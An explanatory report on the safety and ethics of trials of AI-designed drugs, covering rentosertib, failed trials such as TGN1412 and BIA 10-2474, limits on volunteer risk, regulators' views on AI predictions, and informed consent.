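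Some evidence still supports taking the result seriously. Insilico reports larger effects at higher doses, as a working drug would normally produce. Patients on the top dose also had lower blood levels of a protein linked to scarring, and those whose levels fell most tended to gain the most lung capacity. But the trial's main purpose was to test safety, and lung capacity was a secondary measure. Promising early results often fade in this field. In May 2025, Recursion Pharmaceuticals dropped REC-994, its drug for a blood-vessel disorder of the brain, although an earlier trial had found shrinking lesions in 50 percent of patients on the high dose and 28 percent on placebo.

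### Counting the side effects

Trial doctors record every medical problem, or event, that arises during a trial. An event is treatment-emergent if it begins or gets worse after the first dose, whatever its cause. It is treatment-related if the doctors think the drug may have caused it. It is serious if, for example, it kills the patient, threatens their life, requires a hospital stay or causes lasting disability.

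Xu and colleagues found treatment-emergent adverse events of any severity in 13 of 18 patients on 30 milligrams once a day, 15 of 18 on 30 milligrams twice a day, 15 of 18 on 60 milligrams and 12 of 17 on placebo. The groups differ by at most three people, which means little in a trial this small.

The serious events are harder to interpret because accounts of them differ. According to a passage that Drug Discovery and Development quotes from the paper, rates of treatment-related serious events were low and similar across the groups. Insilico's own account omits "treatment-related" and describes a low rate of serious events in general. That is a much stronger claim, because people with a fatal lung disease often end up in hospital whatever drug they take. According to *Safety, tolerability and appropriate use of nintedanib in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, 30.4 percent of patients on nintedanib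 and 30.0 percent on placebo had a serious event in the trials of that drug.

Some news coverage of the rentosertib trial reported serious events from any cause in 7 of 18 patients on the top dose and 3 of 17 on placebo. These counts are unconfirmed, but they would not necessarily contradict the paper, because the trial doctors may have attributed most of the events to the disease. If the counts are correct, serious events from any cause were not "rare", but the difference between the groups would not show that the drug is dangerous. Even if rentosertib caused no serious events, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide in about one trial in four.

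Published accounts also disagree about serious treatment-related events at the top dose. *TechBio 3.0* reports none, while the website News-Medical gives a rate of 11.1 percent, which would be two of 18 patients.

Doctors' opinions about whether a drug caused a symptom are also unreliable. In the nintedanib trials, doctors attributed at least one side effect to the drug in 28.4 percent of the patients on placebo, who had not taken it. The doctors didn't know which patients were on the drug, and many side effects look just like symptoms of an illness. Comparing all adverse events between the groups avoids this problem, but it requires far more than 18 patients per group.

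Liver toxicity, the clearest warning sign, and diarrhoea were the side effects that most often led patients to stop treatment. Insilico reports that side effects cleared up once patients stopped taking the drug, which is somewhat reassuring. The cause of the side effects is uncertain because so many patients were taking other medicines. One of those medicines, nintedanib, gave 62 percent of patients diarrhoea when tested on its own, and a small trial can easily end up with more nintedanib users in one group than another.

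Patients in the trial risked liver injury and harms that nobody had yet seen. In return, they had about a one in four chance of receiving the top dose, and only for 12 weeks. Insilico risked its money and the reputation of its most advanced drug.

### From 12 weeks to a year

Companies often follow a trial like this with a phase 2b trial, which compares doses in a larger group. In China, Insilico went straight to phase 3 instead, as Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports. The first patient received a dose in September 2026. About 320 patients at 47 centres in China will take rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks, and the trial register lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results.

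There is a decent case for skipping phase 2b, because patients with this disease do not have many years to wait and an extra trial would expose more of them to doses that may not work. But only 18 people have taken the top dose so far, for 12 weeks each, or about four patient-years in total. A harm that affects one patient in 20 has a 40 percent chance of not appearing in a group that size. If half the patients in the new trial receive the drug, they will take it for about 160 patient-years in total, so a harm that common would almost certainly appear, and patients in the trial would suffer it.

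Another drug for the same disease shows how much can change between a short trial and a long one. Pliant Therapeutics tested bexotegrast, which it did not promote as AI-designed, for 12 weeks in about 120 patients. Healio (2024) reported side effects in 69.7 percent of patients on the drug and 67.7 percent on placebo, and a smaller share of patients dropped out on the drug than on placebo. Pliant then began a trial planned for 52 weeks but stopped it after an average of about 17 weeks of treatment, according to Fierce Biotech's *Pliant discontinues late-stage lung disease trial for lead asset after safety review*. By then, about 10 percent of patients on bexotegrast had experienced adverse events related to their lung disease, compared with under 3 percent on placebo. Fierce Biotech's *Pliant ends lung disease program after assessing rise in adverse events* reports that the company later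 concluded that both doses had an "unfavorable risk-benefit profile".

Rentosertib acts on a different target from bexotegrast and may well do better, but its 12 weeks of data are no more reassuring than bexotegrast's were. Its phase 3 trial is also small, so it is much less likely to detect uncommon harms than the two main trials of nintedanib, which had 1,061 patients between them.

Patients in the new trial could gain a great deal if the effect on lung capacity is real and lasts. Those on placebo may lose a year in which another treatment could have helped them. How much they lose depends on whether they can keep taking nintedanib or pirfenidone, as patients in the earlier trial could.

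Insilico has more at stake this time because rentosertib is its first drug to reach phase 3. But its investors have already seen gains. The company raised $293 million when it listed its shares in December 2025, and the price soon rose from 24.05 Hong Kong dollars to more than 37. Shareholders who doubt the drug can sell before the results arrive in 2029.

### A failure in ALS

The American company Verge Genomics used an AI platform to discover VRG50635, a drug for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). The disease destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles, and most patients die within a few years. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) counts the drug among the field's high-profile setbacks because it never got beyond an early-stage trial.

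The company had hoped the drug would lower the level of neurofilament light chain, a protein that nerve cells release into the blood when damaged. According to IntuitionLabs, the level rose instead, and the drug missed its main target for effectiveness. The rise might mean that the drug made the nerve damage worse or that the disease took its course, and the marker cannot show which.

The patients risked side effects and a faster decline, and they spent part of a short remaining life on a drug that did not help. Some may also have missed a place in another trial. In return, they had a small chance of slowing a disease that has few treatments. Verge lost its drug and the money it had spent, and then stopped developing drugs by itself. It kept its AI platform, a valuable asset that it now offers to partners.

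The failure fits the phase 2 results described earlier, in which AI has not yet shown much advantage in choosing targets. A trial in ALS patients was probably the only way to find out whether the chosen target mattered in that disease.

### A first-in-human study from 2026

Insilico completed the first human dosing of another drug, ISM8969, in June 2026. It blocks NLRP3, a part of the immune system that sets off inflammation, so it could, for example, leave people less able to fight an infection. Nobody had taken the drug before these volunteers, so their protection depended on laboratory and animal data and on how cautiously the researchers raised the dose. Very little about the results is public so far.

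Healthy volunteers in a study like this may be paid but get no medical benefit, and patients can expect little benefit at the low starting doses.

Unlike a volunteer, the sponsor can spread its risk. Insilico's deal with its partner Hygtia Therapeutics for ISM8969 is worth up to $66 million in initial and later payments. In July 2026, Insilico had eight phase 1 trials under way and 31 drug candidates in all. If ISM8969 fails, the company can hope to recover the loss on another drug, but success in the other seven trials doesn't help a volunteer who suffers permanent liver damage in one.

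### Whether AI origin adds a danger of its own

None of these trials has revealed a type of harm that only an AI-designed drug could cause. Liver injury and diarrhoea are familiar side effects of ordinary medicines. Several of the better-known AI drugs failed because they were ineffective rather than harmful. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment BEN-2293 met its safety goal in a 28-day trial of 91 adults but relieved neither itching nor inflammation. Safety was a problem for others. There were deaths in the SGR-2921 trial, and Exscientia abandoned a cancer drug in 2023 because it doubted that any dose would be both effective and safe enough. But drugs designed without AI also fail in these ways, and phase 1 cancer trials are dangerous in general.

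AI could still add to the risk indirectly, by making untried targets easier to propose. Volunteers who took rentosertib faced more uncertainty than those who took zasocitinib, because doctors already knew something about zasocitinib's target. That uncertainty came from the novelty of rentosertib's target, TNIK, and would have been the same if a scientist had picked TNIK from a journal article. But if AI leads companies to try many more new targets, more volunteers will face it.

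Speed is a less convincing worry, because the time is saved before the animal safety studies that regulators require of any new drug. Insilico says it finds a candidate in 12 to 18 months, compared with two and a half to four years by older methods, and makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per programme. Chemists who make fewer molecules may learn less about the side effects of similar compounds, but nobody has shown that this harms volunteers.

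Far too few trials have been run to rule out an added danger. If safety problems stopped 10 percent of ordinary drugs in phase 1 and 20 percent of AI-designed ones, researchers would need about 200 drugs of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Haque and Sai-Palm found only 60 AI-enabled drugs that had completed phase 1, and with 60 of each kind the chance would be about one in three.

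The good phase 1 pass rates of AI drugs are some evidence against a difference that large, although the choice of well-known targets may partly explain those rates. A fair comparison could be much easier if sponsors had to state in trial registers whether AI chose the target, the molecule or both.

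## How much risk a volunteer may be asked to take

The healthy people who first took rentosertib could not benefit medically from it, yet ethics committees routinely approve such studies. Before approving one, a committee checks that the researchers have removed every risk they can without spoiling the study. The remaining risk must be justified by the possible benefit to the participant or by what doctors will learn. If the trial compares treatments, there must also be equipoise, meaning genuine uncertainty about which is better. *Over-volunteering in Phase I clinical trials* (Fukase and Bompart, 2026) quotes the Declaration of Helsinki as allowing research on people only if the importance of its objective outweighs the risks and burdens to them.

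Nobody has a scale for that weighing. *Exploring the ethics of tuberculosis human challenge models* describes two simple rules that would avoid it. A libertarian rule would allow any risk to which a competent adult validly consents. A consequentialist rule would allow any study whose total expected benefits to everyone outweigh its risks. Neither has wide support. The libertarian rule would let a company run a dangerous and pointless trial if it could find willing people. The consequentialist rule would let the company sacrifice a few volunteers whenever enough later patients stood to gain.

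### Equipoise between treatments

The standard account of equipoise is Benjamin Freedman's *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987). Many writers had taken equipoise to mean that the individual investigator judges the evidence for two treatments to be exactly balanced. Freedman calls this theoretical equipoise and argues that hardly any trial could satisfy it. Researchers start a trial because something makes the new treatment look promising, so the evidence usually favors one treatment before the first patient joins. Even if it is balanced at the start, the first pair of results may upset that balance, since statistically they count for as much as the last pair. Freedman also gives a practical example, a breast cancer trial that closed for lack of patients, largely because the doctors running it already preferred one of the treatments.

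He instead proposes clinical equipoise, which requires that the expert community as a whole has no consensus at the start of the trial about which treatment is better. The design must also make it reasonable to expect that a successful trial will settle the dispute, so a trial too small to change anyone's mind is unethical from the outset. A doctor who would choose the new treatment for her own family may still enrol patients, as long as she accepts that competent colleagues would choose the old one. Equipoise ends once the results would convince any open-minded clinician, even if the trial has years left to run.

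Freedman argues that doctors earn their licences by showing professional knowledge, not "a superior capacity for guessing". This is his answer to patients who might object that they go to a doctor partly for her hunches. By the same reasoning, a model's confident score in favour of a new drug does not end equipoise, so researchers may still give half the patients the old one. The score would end equipoise only if clinicians had seen enough of the model's record to be convinced.

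### Healthy volunteers and an upper limit

Equipoise doesn't help with healthy volunteers, because they have no illness to treat and no expert disputes that not taking part is medically best for them. *Advancing Ethics and Policy for Healthy‐Volunteer Research through a Model‐Organism Framework* adds that phase 1 studies deliberately provoke side effects. Committees also judge one study at a time, and little is known about the cumulative risk to people who join many. Fukase and Bompart report that a register in Japan has shown that 2 to 3 percent of the people screened each year were trying to join a new trial too soon after their last one.

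The knowledge gained must therefore justify all of a healthy volunteer's risk. Ethicists disagree about whether some risks are too high for any amount of knowledge to justify. Segal and Wendler point out in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* (2024) that regulations set no limit on risk for consenting adults, although most committees treat some risks as too high.

Opponents of a limit on risk argue that competent adults may accept great risks for a study of high social value if they understand those risks. Supporters of a limit appeal to the duties researchers owe their volunteers, to equal concern for everyone's basic interests, or to public trust in research. Segal and Wendler find the argument from trust inadequate. It depends on the public finding out, so it gives no reason to object to a very dangerous trial that stays secret. They defend a limit on grounds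 that do not depend on effects outside the trial, such as a loss of public trust.

*SARS-CoV-2 challenge studies*, which discusses trials that deliberately infect volunteers, lists some proposed limits on risk, including a 1 percent risk of death and the risk that living organ donors accept. The 1 percent limit is very permissive. More than 100,000 healthy people take part in phase 1 studies each year, according to Penn Today, so more than 1,000 of them would die annually if every study ran at that limit. Far fewer than one in a hundred living kidney donors die from donating.

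Another, practical reason for a low limit is that committees can badly underestimate the risk of a new drug. A study that appears to carry a 1 percent risk may actually carry a 10 percent risk. *Taking the principle of the primacy of the human being seriously* acknowledges that both the limit and who should set it remain unsettled.

### How often volunteers suffer serious harm

Most studies seem to carry far less risk than any of these limits allow. In 2015, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania pooled 394 phase 1 studies, with 11,028 participants, that Pfizer had run at its own three sites. Penn Today reports that 34 participants (0.31 percent) had a serious adverse event. The drugs caused 11 of these events and study procedures caused 7. The other 16 were unrelated to either. None of the drugs killed anyone or caused a lasting disability. About 64 percent of participants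 had some adverse event, but most of these events were mild.

Later figures are similar. *A Meta-Analysis of Adverse Events in the Phase I Clinical Trials* covers 65 trials at one British unit between 2016 and 2021 and reports 15 serious events among 3,194 participants. Adverse events were less common in the unit's first-in-human trials than in its others, perhaps because many volunteers in first-in-human trials receive very small doses. Pharmaceutical Technology cites an estimate from the British drug industry that drugs under test cause serious events in about 0.02 percent of cases, a fifth of the rate in the Pfizer studies.

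These averages are reassuring about ordinary studies but less informative about the riskiest ones. Fukase and Bompart cite an estimate that about 90 percent of trials in healthy volunteers are not the first test of a new compound in people. Many test, for example, how food affects a drug's absorption. Catastrophes are also too rare to measure in a sample of this size. Zero deaths among 11,028 participants is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 3,700, which would mean 27 deaths a year among 100,000 volunteers. The real number is almost certainly much lower, but the Pfizer data cannot show that.

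Seriously ill patients accept far greater risks. *Risk and surrogate benefit for pediatric Phase I trials in oncology* reviewed 170 trials in children with cancer and found that 2.09 percent of the children had a fatal reaction to the drug, while the cancer responded to treatment in about 10 percent. A committee can approve such a trial because the children have few alternatives and might benefit, but it could not approve the same risk for healthy adults.

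### Three trials that went wrong

In 1993, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health gave 15 patients with hepatitis B what was meant to be a six-month course of fialuridine, an antiviral drug. *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice* (Xu, Nishimura and colleagues, 2014) reports that the drug worked well and caused few side effects for the first eight weeks. By week 13 the researchers had stopped the trial because patients' livers were failing, and the damage continued after the patients stopped taking the drug. Seven patients developed liver failure, of whom five died and two needed transplants.

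Researchers had seen no warning signs in mice, rats, dogs or monkeys. In a study done after the trial, rats tolerated 2,000 times the highest human dose for ten weeks. Earlier human trials were misleading too, because they were short. *The utility of a differentiated preclinical liver model, HepaRG cells* lists four in which researchers had identified no toxicity. According to *2′-Fluorinated nucleoside chemistry for new drug discovery*, four patients died within six months of a two- to four-week course, three of them from liver disease. Researchers suspected the drug only later. That review miscounts the deaths in the 1993 trial, so its other details may also be wrong.

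Better screening for fialuridine's toxicity was possible. *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) reports that woodchucks infected with hepatitis B lost weight and showed cell damage from the twelfth week of treatment. Xu and colleagues gave fialuridine to mice whose livers consisted mostly of human cells. At a high dose the mice were lethargic by the third day, and blood tests showed liver damage at only ten times the human dose. Ordinary mice tolerated the high dose for two weeks. *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models* reports that human liver cells in a dish also reacted to much lower concentrations than rat cells did.

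TeGenero developed TGN1412, an antibody that activated immune cells called T cells, hoping to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. On 13 March 2006, six healthy men in London received a dose 500 times smaller per kilogram of body weight than one monkeys had tolerated. Within minutes they began falling ill. Their T cells released a flood of inflammatory proteins called cytokines, and all six men went into intensive care with failing organs. They survived, but *Living in LALA land* notes that some had permanent injuries.

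Monkeys had seemed a good model because the antibody binds to their T cells about as strongly as to human ones. Nobody knew in 2006 that, in these monkeys, the memory T cells that cause the reaction in people lack the antibody's target, as *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* explains. *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* reports that later work ruled out another explanation, a 4 percent difference between the human and monkey versions of the target, which some researchers had blamed. There had still been hints of danger. Cytokine levels had risen moderately in treated animals, and TeGenero's own brochure for investigators mentioned a possible cytokine reaction.

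BIA 10-2474, a drug from the Portuguese company Bial, blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down a cannabis-like substance the body makes. CenterWatch's *Disclosures bring continued focus to Bial trial* describes the first-in-human trial, which the research firm Biotrial ran in Rennes, France. Groups of volunteers took single doses that rose from 0.25 to 100 milligrams, apparently without trouble. Other groups took daily doses of 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 milligrams for ten days. In January 2016, six men started on 50 milligrams a day. On the fifth evening, one of them went to hospital with stroke-like symptoms and later died. The other five were in hospital within days, and nearly a year later the survivors' problems included memory loss, headaches and tremors.

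ANSM's *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016), an expert inquiry for the French medicines agency, found that the animal data had been wrong about the dose by a factor of at least ten. Studies in monkeys suggested that the drug would block FAAH completely in people at 10 to 40 milligrams, but 5 milligrams was almost enough in the volunteers. The drug was also poorly selective. It began to block other enzymes at 50 to 100 times the concentration needed for FAAH, whereas the ratio for a similar Pfizer drug was about 14,000. The men on 50 milligrams were therefore taking about ten times the dose needed to block FAAH, and the excess may have acted on other enzymes in the brain.

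The safety record of similar drugs was falsely reassuring. Hundreds of people had taken other FAAH blockers without comparable harm, but *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that American and European regulators eventually attributed the harm to effects unique to Bial's molecule.

Sources disagree about whether the animal studies should have stopped the trial. CenterWatch cites a confidential report in which an official at the French agency described brain and nerve damage in several animal species. But the French government's inspectors, IGAS (2016), judged the animal data sufficient to allow human dosing. A clearer warning came during the trial, when two volunteers on 10 milligrams had blurred and double vision. The investigator did not consider these symptoms relevant, and they did not recur at 20 milligrams.

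### How a cautious trial proceeds

Regulators tightened the rules for first-in-human trials after London and again after Rennes. The older way to choose a starting dose is to find the highest dose that does animals no observable harm, convert it to a human equivalent and divide by a safety factor, commonly ten. The starting dose of TGN1412 had a much wider margin than that and was still far too high. The alternative is to use tests on human cells as well as animals to estimate the smallest dose that would have any biological effect in people, and to start at or below that dose. This is safer for a drug that stimulates the immune system, because the intended effect can cause the harm.

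One person then takes the drug before the rest of the group, often alongside another who takes a placebo. In London, the staff infused all six men within a short time, and the first was already ill when they reached the last. Waiting a day would probably have limited the harm to one man. But waiting helps only if the harm appears before the wait ends. The first man in Rennes fell ill on the fifth day, and the fialuridine patients fell ill after about three months.

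If the first person stays well, the researchers dose the others in the group, then raise the dose with each new group. Before each increase they should review the side effects, the amount of drug in the blood and, ideally, how strongly the drug is acting on its target. Bial did not use data on the drug's action to choose its doses, and the rules did not require it to. Those data could have shown that 5 milligrams blocked nearly all the enzyme, which would have been a strong reason not to raise the dose to 50. David Webb, then president of the British Pharmacological Society, described the researchers as "flying blind". Bial replies that earlier results gave no sign of danger and that the official inquiries considered the accident unpredictable.

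The increases should also get smaller as the dose rises. Bial doubled its daily dose three times and then multiplied it by two and a half, which the French experts considered too abrupt. The first man to fall ill had taken 250 milligrams over five days, more in total than anyone before him. Total dose matters if a drug builds up in the brain, as the experts thought this one probably did.

Researchers also write stopping rules before the trial begins. One such rule halts dosing for everyone after a single serious, unexplained illness, until doctors know the cause. In Rennes, the staff gave the other five men a sixth dose the morning after the first man went to hospital, without waiting for his brain scan, because they did not at first think the drug could be responsible. A firm rule would have taken that decision away from people who had reason to hope the drug was safe. But stopping cannot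 reverse damage already under way, as the fialuridine patients showed.

The trial site also needs staff who can recognise and treat the most likely emergency. Attarwala notes that the London trial took place in a leased private unit, which delayed treatment, and that the investigators were not prepared for a cytokine reaction.

### Judging the likely benefit first

These precautions limit how many people a dangerous drug injures, but someone still has to take it first. Jonathan Kimmelman, who worked on the participant counts described earlier, argues that reviewers should begin by judging how strong the evidence is that the drug will help patients. He developed this argument with the philosopher Alex John London and applied it to the Rennes trial with Carole Federico in 2017. Only the value of the knowledge can justify a healthy volunteer's risk, so even a small risk is unjustified if the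 drug has almost no prospect of helping anyone.

At present the sponsor makes that judgment. Kimmelman told CNN, as CenterWatch reports, that no regulation provides for an independent assessment of a new drug's clinical promise before people take it. He and Federico found the case for Bial's drug very weak. At least five similar drugs had already failed to help patients, and Bial's brochure offered only two animal studies as evidence that the drug might work. Both showed moderate effects, and in one, a drug already on the market had relieved pain better, but Bial left that result out of its summary figure. The doses given to mice also made it impossible to estimate an effective dose for people. This mattered for safety too, because researchers who do not know the effective dose cannot easily tell when they are giving too much.

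One objection is that animal studies predict benefit so poorly that reviewers would reject good drugs along with bad ones. This is a serious problem if reviewers demand strong proof, but much less serious if they ask only for sound animal experiments, the record of similar drugs and a reasonable estimate of the effective dose. Another objection is that companies already have a financial reason not to test hopeless drugs, but the Rennes trial is evidence against relying on that.

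### Whether an AI prediction can replace other evidence

Some people hope that AI will make much of this testing unnecessary. They argue that animal studies predict human results poorly, that AI models trained on human data can do better, and that insisting on the worse predictor is wasteful and cruel to animals. In their view, a good enough prediction could replace the animal study and eventually the trial in patients.

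The three disasters support the first premise only in part. Fialuridine passed its animal tests, but some animals given Bial's drug fell ill or died, and officials judged that the trial could still proceed. Harm in people is also less likely when animal studies find none, as the figures from Filipova and colleagues showed.

The FDA has nevertheless accepted much of the criticism. In April 2025 it announced a plan to phase out animal testing for monoclonal antibodies and some other drugs, in favour of computer models, lab-grown human tissue and existing data from people. Antibodies are a sensible place to start, since even monkeys were a poor guide to TGN1412. But the substitutes for animal tests differ greatly. Experiments on living human cells, which can react in ways nobody has predicted, eventually exposed fialuridine's danger.

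Whether AI predicts a drug's safety better than animal tests do depends on the drug. A model may do very well with a molecule that resembles thousands of known ones. A model might have flagged the poor selectivity of Bial's drug, but one that relied on the record of other FAAH blockers would have rated the drug safe. In 2006, no database recorded the difference between monkey and human T cells that made TGN1412 look harmless in monkeys.

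In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA proposed to assess an AI model's credibility for one stated use at a time. The sponsor defines the question and the model's role in answering it. The more the decision depends on the model, and the worse the consequences of a mistake, the more evidence the sponsor must provide that the model is reliable. A model that helps choose between two doses in a closely watched trial would therefore need less evidence than one that is the only reason for skipping an animal study. Hayes-Mota complains in *AI And Drug Development Decisions* that the FDA's framework does not cover the tools companies use to discover drugs. This gap matters less for volunteers if a company still has to show by other means that the drug is safe enough to test.

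Companies should not necessarily drop animal studies even if a model predicts better, because the studies may detect harmful drugs that the model misses. Suppose that 100 out of every 1,000 candidate drugs would seriously harm people. Animal studies detect 48 percent of these, in line with the estimate cited earlier, and an AI model detects 70 percent. The model alone would let 30 harmful drugs through. If the two methods make unrelated mistakes, using both would let through only about 16, so dropping the animal studies would send 14 more harmful drugs into first-in-human trials. If animal studies miss every drug that the model misses, dropping them would not increase the risk to volunteers. Companies could find out which case is closer to the truth by using both methods for a few years and comparing the results.

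Replacing trials in patients would be a much bigger step. In *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (August 2026), the law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi propose that the FDA state which uncertainty each required study is meant to resolve, and accept other evidence that resolves it. They say a trial may be unnecessary for a biosimilar, a near copy of an existing biological medicine, because laboratory comparison with the original can leave little for a trial to discover. But they insist on a trial for an Alzheimer's drug aimed at a target that nobody has validated in people.

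Biosimilars are a weaker precedent for AI than they may seem. Regulators can approve a biosimilar without a new trial because earlier trials of the original medicine provide evidence from patients, and because chemists measure the copy instead of predicting how it will behave.

Epstein and Niazi worry that sponsors will use the speed of AI discovery to press for smaller trials or none, and so shift unresolved risk onto patients. Suppose a drug kills one in 200 people who take it. In a trial that gives it to 1,000 people, about five will die from it, and investigators have a fair chance of noticing when they compare them with a control group. If 100,000 patients take it in its first year on the market, about 500 will die from it, and their doctors may blame the disease. Epstein and Niazi therefore want sponsors to check their models against outcomes in real patients, not just against other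 models, and to keep monitoring drugs after approval.

### The cost of waiting

Patients also die while they wait for trials to finish. Suppose a disease kills 20,000 people a year, and a drug about to enter a three-year trial has a 60 percent chance of halving that number. Waiting for the result would lead to 18,000 additional deaths on average. Nobody can identify the people the drug would have saved, just as nobody can identify those who would have benefited from a good drug that a strict filter rejects. Epstein and Niazi accept part of this argument and want the FDA to work faster and to stop requiring trials that have become a ritual.

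But the estimate depends heavily on the 60 percent, which only earlier trials in people can justify. For a drug that nobody has taken yet, the chance might be 12 percent, as in the earlier invented example. The average number of lives lost by waiting three years then falls to 3,600, before subtracting the people the drug would injure. There can be many of them. Fialuridine looked like a success after eight weeks, but nearly half of the patients in the trial then suffered liver failure. Without a control group, doctors might also take years to discover that a drug is useless, and patients who could buy it would have less reason to join a trial.

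The argument from delay is strongest when a disease is fatal, no treatment exists and the drug has already done well in patients. Even then, approving the drug provisionally while a trial continues may be better than abandoning the trial.

### Dying patients and treatments for one person

In the United States, the federal Right to Try Act of 2018 lets some patients ask a company for an unapproved drug that has completed phase 1. The patient must have a life-threatening disease, have run out of approved treatments, and be unable to join a trial. The patient also needs a doctor's support, but neither the FDA nor an ethics committee has to agree. The company can refuse. An older route, expanded access, requires FDA permission and ethics review, and the FDA grants nearly all requests.

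The libertarian rule is most persuasive here, because these patients have little time and few alternatives. But a drug can still shorten their lives or fill their last months with side effects. Completing phase 1 is also weak evidence in a drug's favor. Most drugs that get that far still fail later, and fialuridine had been through several short trials before the fatal one. The FDA already granted almost every request, so the law removed a safety check but left the main obstacle, which is often the company's unwillingness to supply the drug.

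Some diseases are too rare for an ordinary trial. In 2025, doctors treated a baby known as KJ, who had carbamoyl-phosphate synthetase 1 deficiency, a disorder that lets toxic ammonia build up in the blood, with a therapy designed for his particular genetic mutation. AABB's *FDA Leaders Propose New Regulatory Pathway for Bespoke Therapies* (2025) describes how two FDA leaders, Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, used such a case to illustrate a "plausible mechanism pathway". OTS's *FDAs Plausible Mechanism Pathway for Personalized Therapies* (2026) explains the reason for the pathway: nobody can assemble enough patients with the same mutation for a randomised trial.

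The FDA published draft guidance on 23 February 2026. Despite the name, it creates no new approval pathway, and sponsors must still meet the existing legal standards, according to McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies*. The change concerns the evidence that can meet them. PharmTech's *Impacts of FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework for Ultra-Rare Disease Therapies* (2026) lists what a sponsor must do:

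- identify the abnormality that causes the disease
- show that the therapy acts on that abnormality or close to it
- confirm that the therapy reached its target or made the intended edit
- compare the results with good records of untreated patients

BioSpace's *FDA’s Bespoke Pathway To Focus on Gene Editing and RNA-Based Treatments* reports that one well-controlled study with confirmatory evidence can then be enough for approval. Foley Hoag's *FDA Leadership Outlines “Plausible Mechanism” Pathway for Bespoke Therapies* adds that success in several patients can support approval of the underlying technology, so that developers can adapt it to other mutations. Monitoring continues after approval.

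Comparison with untreated patients works well if the disease follows a predictable course and the therapy changes it dramatically, but badly if patients have good and bad years anyway. A plausible mechanism gives limited protection against harm. TGN1412 had one and did activate T cells, but so violently that it nearly killed the volunteers. A therapy that corrects a known genetic fault is much more likely to help than one that blocks a protein that may not matter. Knowing the fault gives less assurance about harms, such as an edit in the wrong place that could cause cancer years later.

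Someone who receives a therapy made for them alone is the only participant in a first-in-human trial. Nobody else can take the therapy first, although doctors can still start with a low dose. If developers reuse the same technology and publish what happened, each patient's experience can help protect the next.

This exception applies only when a randomised trial is impossible. It does not cover an AI-designed drug for a common disease, however plausible the drug's mechanism, if the only objection to a trial is that it would be slow and expensive.

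## Consent and the fair choice of volunteers

Even when a committee has found a trial's risk acceptable, volunteers must also accept it by giving informed consent. A good consent form does not show that it was fair to ask them rather than someone else.

Suppose a company needs 40 healthy men for the first human test of a baldness pill that it plans to sell for $3,000 a year. It recruits only at a homeless shelter near its clinic, because the men there are easy to reach and have time to spare. A doctor explains the risks clearly, every man who joins passes a short quiz on them, and a third of the men decline without penalty. The volunteers' consent is valid, but the company has put all the risk on people who could not afford the pill, when it could have advertised to the whole city.

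*Solidarity and the ethics of exposing others to risk in medical research* argues that some offers are wrong even when a competent, informed adult would accept them. Its examples include appeals for heroic self-sacrifice and offers to people with so few alternatives that they accept something they would otherwise never consider.

### What researchers must disclose

Under the World Medical Association's *WMA Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), researchers must tell volunteers a study's purpose and risks, who is funding it, any conflicts of interest, what volunteers receive for taking part, and what help is available to anyone who is harmed. They must explain this in plain language and make sure volunteers have understood it before asking for a signature. Researchers remain responsible for protecting volunteers even after they consent.

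In the 1979 Belmont Report (published online by the US health department as *Read the Belmont Report*), a US national commission considered how much research volunteers should be told. Malpractice law often requires doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know. The commission thought this standard too low for research, because volunteers take on risks that their own care does not require. It suggested telling them what a "reasonable volunteer" would need to know, given that the procedure is not necessary for their care and that perhaps nobody fully understands it.

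Even careful disclosure depends on the quality of the data behind it. When Insilico announced its first results for rentosertib, the trade publication GEN reported that lung capacity had fallen by 62.3 millilitres on placebo, about three times the fall in the published paper. The top dose therefore looked about 161 millilitres better than placebo, compared with 119 in the paper. An American trial of the drug was recruiting at the time, and Insilico's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, said the good news was likely to speed up enrolment. Anyone who joined because of the early figures relied on an estimated benefit that later shrank by about a quarter.

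### Taking research for treatment

A doctor chooses the treatment that seems best for the patient, while a researcher follows a plan designed to produce knowledge, which may assign the drug by chance and fix the dose in advance. People who miss this difference have what ethicists call the therapeutic misconception. Henderson, Churchill and colleagues (2007), in *Clinical Trials and Medical Care*, trace the term to interviews with psychiatric patients that Paul Appelbaum and colleagues reported in 1982. They add that researchers had still not agreed on a definition, which makes it hard to measure how common the misconception is.

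Estimates of how common the misconception is vary widely. Interviewers found it in 68 percent of one group of patients in phase 1 cancer trials. They later questioned 98 similar patients and also asked what each thought the question meant, since a patient who says that a trial is "to help me" may be giving a personal reason for joining. This time only 12 percent definitely had the misconception, although the interviewers could not classify another 24.5 percent.

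*Informed consent in cancer clinical drug trials in China* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports much higher figures from a survey of 170 participants in cancer drug trials at one Beijing hospital. Of these, 91.2 percent mistook the trial for standard treatment, and 80 percent believed that drugs in trials would not cause severe side effects. More than half said their doctors had offered no alternative to the trial, and another 41.2 percent were not sure. Some of these patients may also have misread the questions, but that can hardly explain what they believed about side effects.

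Liu and colleagues found only six usable studies from two decades, so nobody knows how typical the hospital was. The studies also describe investigators who exaggerated benefits, and doctors who accepted a family's agreement in place of the patient's. Families in China often hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient, who then cannot give informed consent to a cancer trial. Rentosertib treats a different disease, but these findings are a reason to look closely at how its Chinese trials obtain consent.

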